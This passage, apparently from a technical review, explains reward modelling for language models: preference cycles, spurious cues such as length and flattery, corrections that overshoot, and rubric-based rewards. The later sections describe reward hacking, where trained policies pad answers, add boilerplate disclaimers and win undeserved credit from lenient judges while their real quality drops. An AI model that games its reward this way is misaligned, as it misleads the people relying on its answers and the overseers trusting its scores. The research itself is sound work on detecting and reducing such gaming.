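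Language models used in place of human raters can also make inconsistent choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a test in which the open model gpt-oss-20b had to choose whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Random variation and prompt wording couldn't explain such inconsistencies in any of the models tested. Several rankings together predicted each model's choices better than one ranking did, much as they would for a small group of raters who disagreed.

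People may also find two options impossible to compare. Someone choosing between a dinner that is good for them and one they would love might have no preference, without considering the two equally good. One sign is that a small improvement to one dinner, such as slightly fresher cabbage, doesn't decide the choice, though it would if the two were equally good. Holliday and colleagues count raters who are indifferent separately from those who state no preference, but the standard training loss uses only definite choices. If the rating form forces a choice, the rater might as well pick at random, and the reward model learns to score the dinners as equal.

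A different limit applies to behaviour over several steps. Rewards in reinforcement learning usually depend only on the current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that rewards of this kind can't express some preferences over behaviour, for example wanting an agent on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

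The dinner planner runs into this if an eater wants variety. Suppose it serves rice or cabbage on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the eater is happy as long as the two dinners differ. If each evening has its own reward, the totals for the four possible menus satisfy

$$V_{\text{rice, cabbage}} + V_{\text{cabbage, rice}} = V_{\text{rice, rice}} + V_{\text{cabbage, cabbage}}$$

because both sides add up the same four rewards. The two varied menus can't both score higher than the two repetitive ones. In small simulated environments, Abel and colleagues found that under nearly all the conditions they tried, some randomly chosen tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient method that finds a reward if one exists and reports when none does.

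This limit is easy to avoid if the reward is based on more information. A reward that scores the whole week's menu, or that takes yesterday's meal as an input, can favour variety. Language models usually receive one reward for a complete reply, so the proof does not rule out rewarding consistency or variety within that reply. The limit matters more for qualities that build up over many conversations.

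### How much a reward needs to represent

A reward can be useful without representing every preference. Skalse and colleagues point out that if several rewards all lead to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which is the true one. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier trained to recognise the outputs raters chose could also do this. The right order is enough for picking the best of several recipes, but not quite enough for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores also affect the policy.

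Cycles may do little damage. If the planner wrongly treats the fried rice, the soup and the omelette as equally good, the eater still gets a decent dinner, and all three can rank above a bowl of plain vinegar. Pooling is a more serious problem because it can put the wrong option first, and the fitted reward does not show that people disagreed.

Some methods do not give each output a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a preference model that can represent cycles because it uses several numbers for each output. Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy to win pairwise comparisons against the strongest possible rival policy. With little or no penalty for drift, the trained policy would serve A to the 60/40 population and would serve each dinner a third of the time to the three equal camps.

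Nash learning also has faults. Holliday and colleagues show that if the penalty for drift is too low, an output can become less likely after gaining support from raters. The result can also depend on the order in which a developer trains on two batches of ratings. Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy without a separate reward model, avoids both problems but inherits the Borda ranking.

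None of these methods can satisfy both groups with a single dinner. In the 60/40 example, one number per dinner perfectly represents each user's ranking. A separate reward for each user would therefore remove the conflict, if the developer could collect enough comparisons from each one.

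## Style as an unintended cue for quality

If raters usually picked the longer of two recipes because it explained more, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward length itself, and a dinner-planning AI trained with that reward model will then learn to pad its recipes. In this case, researchers would call length a spurious cue.

### Is length spurious?

Lamparth and colleagues give a definition that depends on which other features someone is keeping track of. Let $Q$ be the true quality of an answer to request $x$, and let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ be the listed features, such as length, politeness and number of headings. Feature $i$ is spurious if the average quality

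$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q \mid x, \phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\right]$$

stays the same when $\phi_i$ changes and the other features don't. A spurious feature does damage when it also predicts people's ratings, because a reward model can then pick it up.

Suppose two recipes have the same steps, times and quantities, but one opens with 200 words about the writer's grandmother. If the opening makes no difference to the cook, length is a spurious cue for quality. If it annoys the cook, length does affect quality and isn't spurious by this definition, but a reward model that favours length makes a worse error because it prefers the worse recipe.

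If nobody has listed completeness as a feature, the classification changes again and length counts as relevant. Longer recipes are more likely to include the boiling time for the rice, so when two recipes match on the other listed features, the longer one is better on average. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition can classify a partly misleading feature as relevant. They also point out that preference data alone isn't enough to determine which features are spurious.

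### How a mild preference becomes a rule

Raters' preference for longer answers is fairly small. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open datasets in which raters chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data favour length much more strongly.

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests one way a reward model can turn a slight preference for length into a consistent one. Suppose raters choose the longer recipe 60% of the time, and a reward model can detect nothing about a recipe except its length. The best fit is a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, in favour of the longer recipe. That predicts the 60% correctly, but it gives the longer recipe the higher reward in every pair. Real reward models detect far more than length, but they may still rely on length when the other features they detect don't show which answer is right.

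### Setting style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested how often this happens. They collected a right and a wrong answer to each of a set of questions in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, bold type and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three levels of difficulty:

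| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that always favored the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy comparisons, where that answer is correct, and 0% on Hard comparisons, where it is wrong. The best of nearly 40 reward models scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, so it rated the wrong answer higher in more than half of the Hard comparisons. Its Hard scores in mathematics and code were only 28.4% and 30.7%.

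In one example, a reward model gave a single sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

The three styles differ in more than appearance. In the chat questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed correct answers average 351. A detailed answer with one error may contain much correct material that the short answer leaves out, so a reward model that scores it higher isn't necessarily responding to length alone.

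Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models with the policies trained on them, all from the existing Tulu 2.5 series. Policies relied less on style when their reward models did better on the Hard chat comparisons, but four models are weak evidence of a trend.

### Changing one cue at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five cues separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to strengthen the cue. The model then rewrote that version to remove the cue. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any quirks added by rewriting would be in both versions.

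Three people judged each pair. The tested models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and reward models disagreed with it more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across the five cues, the correlation between having more of the cue and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Three language models prompted as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

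Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. They generated a wrong answer, a right answer and a wordier version of the right answer for each of a set of school mathematics problems. The original right answers averaged 171 words and the wordier versions 477. A reward model unaffected by length would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often with either version.

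None of the five reward models judged right answers consistently regardless of length. An older model did no better than chance when the right answer was of ordinary length, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models were instead more likely to reject a right answer if it was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

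The same reward models also penalized hedging. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, although the hedged ones would mislead a reader less.

Agreement with the user was another cue. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. All five reward models also gave slightly higher or lower rewards to text typical of particular language models.

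Some of these faults are easy to reduce. To correct for length, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over wordy answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents wordiness. They removed the component along that direction from the activations before the reward model computed its score. This reduced the biases for length and hedging, and left accuracy on a general benchmark almost unchanged. It didn't work for agreement, because any edit that weakened the reward models' preference for answers that agree with mistaken users also weakened their preference for answers that agree with users who were right.

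### Corrections that overshoot

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with extra pairs in which the answer people had chosen was preferred to a version of the rejected answer with a stylistic cue, such as jargon, strengthened. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training them to penalise both moved them further from people's judgements.

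RM-Bench can reveal an overshoot if someone reports all three levels. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested an existing correction that estimates how much reward goes with each length and subtracts it. These are the results for two reward models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
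| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The correction brought GRM's three scores close together, as should happen when style stops mattering. FsfairX now did best when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, so the correction had made it penalise elaborate answers. Neither reward model improved on the Normal comparisons, where only the content differs.

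Wang and colleagues corrected a reward model by changing how much each training pair counted. The model gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same. A gain on Hard alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model has become better at recognising right answers.

Lamparth and colleagues found a likely cause of some overshoots when they tested the same length correction on five other reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four newer reward models then tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. Some requests need longer answers than others, so a correction fitted to all requests together can be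 wrong for each one. This matters for training with GRPO, which compares only answers to the same request.

Whether a correction has helped can also depend on the measure used. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose training data for a language model, with and without a simple length penalty. With the penalty, the language model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 49.7% to 46.9%, but its score on a version of the same test that adjusts for length rose from 37.8% to 44.0%.

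### How public rankings adjust for style

Public chatbot rankings have to choose between these yardsticks too, because they rely on visitors' votes between pairs of answers. LMSYS (2024), which started the ranking Chatbot Arena, introduced a version with "style control" in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each chatbot a strength $s$. Style control adds a term for each difference in style between the two answers:

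$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The four differences $z$ are in length, headings, bold type and lists, and the fit estimates how much each one sways voters. The length difference is divided by the total length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short.

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 60% of votes, a gap of about 0.4 in log-odds, and A's answers are 300 tokens long while B's are 200. The length difference as a share of the combined length is 100/500, or 0.2. If the fitted weight on length is 2, length accounts for the whole gap, and the two chatbots are rated equally strong.

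In the original data, length had by far the largest effect of the four. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the search ranking began to default to the version without style control, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some votes for the advantage a response gets from appearing on the left or from coming from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, introduced a similar control for emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes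 a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

These adjustments can also take away credit that a chatbot deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which may make it both longer and better. The regression can't separate the explanation's contribution to such an answer's advantage from that of its length. Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials to do this.

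### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a policy with a length penalty, to see what else would change. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it for 600 steps with GRPO. The reward was the score from a well-regarded reward model minus a charge for length:

$$R = R_{\text{model}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

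They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 25 tokens longer must score 2 points higher on the reward model to end up with the same net reward.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
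| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

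Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one spurious cue leads training to push the policy towards another. Dropping hedges shortens a response, which reduces the length penalty, and it may also raise the score because reward models tend to score hedged responses lower.

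It is less clear why accuracy fell. The model may have stopped working through questions before answering, which would also shorten its responses and has little to do with confidence. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other models.

The model's tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty could also favour flattery. In a separate test, eight language models replied to people describing a conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

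### Why a benchmark of fixed answers misses this

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence, and a developer removes the bonus for length. What happens to confidence depends on the policy the developer then trains. If the features of its answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them, removing a bonus of $a$ per unit of length changes the average of any other feature $j$ by

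$$\Delta_j = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \phi_j)$$

where β is the price of drifting from the starting model and the covariance is over the starting model's answers to the same request.

Suppose the length bonus is removed for two dinner planners, with β at 1. The first adds caveats such as "check that the rice is soft" equally often to short and long recipes. Its recipes become half a standard deviation shorter than they would have been with the bonus, but no more confident. The second puts most of its caveats in long recipes, giving length and confidence a correlation of −0.6. Its recipes shorten by the same amount, but they also become 0.3 standard deviations more confident, which is the change in length multiplied by the correlation (−0.5 × −0.6). If its longer recipes were also more accurate, accuracy would fall by the same rule.

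A benchmark of fixed recipes gives the corrected reward model the same score in both cases, because neither planner wrote those recipes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score computed on a fixed set of answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Changing only the starting model can move a correction between four of the six outcomes in this table, namely those in the top and bottom rows:

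| True quality of the trained policy | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

To find out which outcome has occurred, a developer has to train one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare their answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this from at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. Using each reward to pick the best of many answers can substitute for training and takes less compute. Both tests cover only the cues that someone thought to measure. They also need a measure of true quality, which is easy to get for factual questions but hard to get for judgments such as whether a recipe sounds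 inviting.

A review of 30 published corrections for unintended cues such as style found that none came with enough evidence to confirm a success. In five cases, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another 12, researchers reported a better policy but didn't track the other cues, and for the remaining 13 they didn't measure whether the policy had improved. Many of these corrections may well work, but they haven't been tested in a way that would show it.

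In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to depend less on several cues at once, then trained two small policies, each once with the original reward model and once with the edited one. Both policies were less wordy and less flattering with the edited version. A separate judge model rated the quality of one policy's answers 4.53 out of 10 with the edited version and 4.29 with the original. The other policy's ratings were about the same with both. The paper doesn't report the trained policies' confidence, which is the cue that changed under the length penalty.

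### Don't people want good formatting?

If users like headings and lists, correcting for them might remove a real preference. The evidence from Bharadwaj and colleagues partly supports this objection. In a sample of ordinary training data, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The preference was even clearer in the controlled pairs, so better answers tending to have more lists can't fully explain it. By the definition above, a layout that makes an answer easier to use isn't spurious.

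People can like lists and still prefer a right answer without one to a wrong answer with one. RM-Bench only compares right answers with wrong ones, so a reward model could prefer good formatting among right answers and still score 100% on all three difficulty levels, as long as formatting never outweighed an error. A gate that counts style only when an answer is correct has the same effect.

A developer should aim to give formatting about as much weight as people do, which may not be zero. The right weight depends on the request. Numbered steps probably help someone who is cooking, but might seem odd in a reply to someone whose dinner party has just gone badly.

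## Rubrics: dividing a quality into checkable items

What makes a reply good depends on the request, so a developer can give each request its own rubric and have a judge model mark the criteria one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to education, where a rubric turns a marker's unspoken sense of quality into explicit standards that other markers can apply.

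### From a list to a reward

Someone, usually a language model, writes the criteria for a request and gives each one a weight. The weight is positive for something a good reply contains and negative for a fault. The policy then writes several replies, and the judge model marks every criterion as met or not met for each of them. A formula turns the marks into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

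$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. A reply earns the weight of every good feature it has and every fault it avoids, as a share of the total weight. A small rubric for the dinner planner might give these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Marked as | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
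| States the salt per portion | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Numbers its steps | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Contains an allergen | −4 | Not met | 4 |

The recipe earns 9 points out of 12, so its reward is 0.75.

A blank page would earn 4/12, because it contains no allergen. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It subtracts the weight of each fault and divides by the positive weights alone, which would give the recipe 5/8 and the blank page zero. For any one request, the two formulas differ only in scale and offset, so GRPO would train the policy the same way with either.

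Like any weighted sum, both formulas let good features make up for a serious fault. A recipe that contains an allergen but meets the other two criteria earns 8/12, while a safe recipe that numbers its steps but leaves out the salt earns 7/12. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if a reply clearly fails an essential criterion.

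A verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*. If the criterion has a weight of 1 and a program decides whether the reply meets it, the formula gives 1 or 0. A rubric can also combine criteria checked by a program, such as a 50-word limit, with criteria checked by a judge model, such as "sounds inviting". Yu and colleagues do this for questions about images. A language model finds the relevant value in the reply without seeing the right answer, which it might otherwise copy, and a program checks the value. A judge model marks only the remaining criteria. On three sets of training data, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained with a verifiable reward for the whole task.

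Partial credit also reduces the number of groups in which every response gets the same reward. GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The three criteria above allow eight different totals, while a pass-or-fail check allows two. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups when the reward was pass-or-fail, compared with 44% when it combined a four-item rubric with a graded search score. The search score probably accounts for some of that increase.

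### Early results

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each rubric has seven or eight criteria on average. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, the criteria with the most weight require the right formula and a recommended dose of about 150 units. Criteria with less weight require the steps of the calculation and a reason for not correcting the whole deficit at once.

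The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with a reward in which the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains. A smaller experiment, trained on HealthBench's own prompts, shows where the improvement came from:

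| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer brought most of the gain, and turning that answer into a checklist added about four points. Using one generic rubric for every question did worse because it left out criteria specific to each question.

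HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so a policy that has learned to satisfy checklists has an advantage on it. The gain on the multiple-choice test suggests that the policy learned something more general, but that gain was much smaller.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge marks criteria incorrectly or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their study to distinguish these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics.

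Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end, most of the new things the policy had learned under the weak judge were ways to get undeserved credit. Undeserved credit rose similarly in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the policy with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

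The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement. For example, a recipe might have to state the amount of salt and a way to reduce it, but state only the amount. In 35%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it had been stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

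Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether judges look for the required content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers to delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the assistant to ask where a patient lives, and the judge credited an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

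### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models on 500 medical prompts. With the rubrics in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

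| | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The panel's instructions may have widened the gap, because the models were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by only 0.24, although these answers had also lengthened less.

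The makeup of the rubrics may explain the decline. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria into those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and those that reward the absence of a fault, such as a false statement. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to paste into any medical answer.

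A rubric writer can list what a good answer should include by going through a reference answer, which contains a limited number of facts, and turning each fact into a criterion for the judge to check. The reference answer doesn't list possible defects, so the writer has to think of each one in advance. Dantzig, for example, didn't think to limit salt when he used a computer to plan his diet. A general criterion such as "contains no errors" covers many defects at once, but the judge then has to find them without guidance. And because it is a single item, further errors don't lower the score after the first.

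Adding material therefore raises the expected reward. If an extra tip about leftovers has a one-in-five chance of meeting a criterion worth 3 of 12 points, it adds 0.05 to the reward on average. The tip may also have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but that doesn't lower the reward if no criterion covers the mistake.

This explanation fits the results, but Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They did not train a model on a rubric with more absence criteria to see whether the decline would stop.

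### How far to trust the panel

The panel is also made of language models, so its verdicts can be wrong. The researchers compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion marks in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel models scored 79 to 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

By this measure, the strong judge is as good as the models that checked it. Some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the panel rejected in medicine may therefore have been panel errors. The weak judge was only about five points behind, which seems too little to explain a rejection rate of 65%, but the experts marked answers from older models that had not been trained with either judge. Training favours answers that the judge overrates, so a judge that does reasonably well on ordinary answers can do much worse on answers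 from a model trained on its scores.

The experts marked individual criteria, while the overall preference for the untrained model comes entirely from the panel. Such preferences can depend on which model does the judging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar experiment in which two models compared answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%. The medical decline therefore has support from several model families, but settling the science results will take human readers.

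### Missing penalties or the wrong total?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores. In its main experiment, rubric training raised a small model's score on ordinary HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer is right for the particular user. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters. One of the physicians' criteria for that case required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

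The cause was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effect of the deletion was no larger than noise.

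They then trained models with the same criteria but different ways of turning the marks into a reward:

| Reward | Right for this user | Ordinary criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
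| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone was not the problem. A single overall score did as well as the most elaborate scheme. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. But a single score makes it harder to see which criterion an answer failed, so the rubric loses some of its appeal.

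None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. Credit still adds up across groups, and answers under the best grouped scheme were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because padding can gain points when separate scores are added up, and it loses few points when penalties are missing.

The opposite happened in creative and practical writing. Appropriateness rose by 16 points after training with a plain weighted sum, and both models that compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not settle why. One suggestion is that models trained for writing work new material into the text, while medical models append it. Motwani and colleagues had less success with a fixed rubric for short stories, so good results in writing are not guaranteed.

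### Stronger judges and added penalties

Replacing the weak judge has the clearest evidence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, using a strong judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, though each result comes from a single training run. A stronger judge also costs more to run, and it can't score criteria that are missing from the rubric.

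The evidence that adding penalties to a rubric helps is weak. Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for likely mistakes, and the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without them. They suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes another model will make. HealthBench may also be a poor test of penalties, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that presence criteria carry 76.1% of its weight. A model that made fewer unlisted mistakes might not score higher.

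*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a stricter kind of penalty, called cancelling conditions, which extra material in the same group cannot offset. Before training, these conditions changed the effect of recommending a needless medical test from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 5.8. But removing them from the trained version lowered its score by only 2.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

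### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look "well organised", therefore earns credit only some of the time. The judge scores all the answers in a group on the same reduced rubric, so the comparison stays fair. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

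They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to new questions every 20 steps. These are the stronger model's scores for the largest policy, which had 8 billion parameters:

| | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best point in training | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
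| Science, best point in training | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, dropout improved the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the late medical score slightly worse than using them all, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

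Leaving out criteria at random works less well when a rubric contains near-copies of the same requirement, as rubrics often do. If three criteria all reward a neat layout and each has a 50% chance of being left out independently, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving them out together raises this to 50%, and in the experiments it improved results further at every model size.

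A different scheme, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suspect that this scheme gives the most weight to the criteria the policy is learning to game.

The best scores were close with and without dropout. In the medical runs, the peak model without dropout was slightly better than the model late in training with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop training.

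### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can't account for tricks the policy hasn't discovered yet, so Fan and Yoon revise theirs after each stage of training. They give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the current policy often fails, and a language model rewrites unclear criteria. For instance, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They keep a rewrite only if it preserves the original meaning and brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel on separate answers. They also require the judge to check that an answer contains and supports what it gets credit for.

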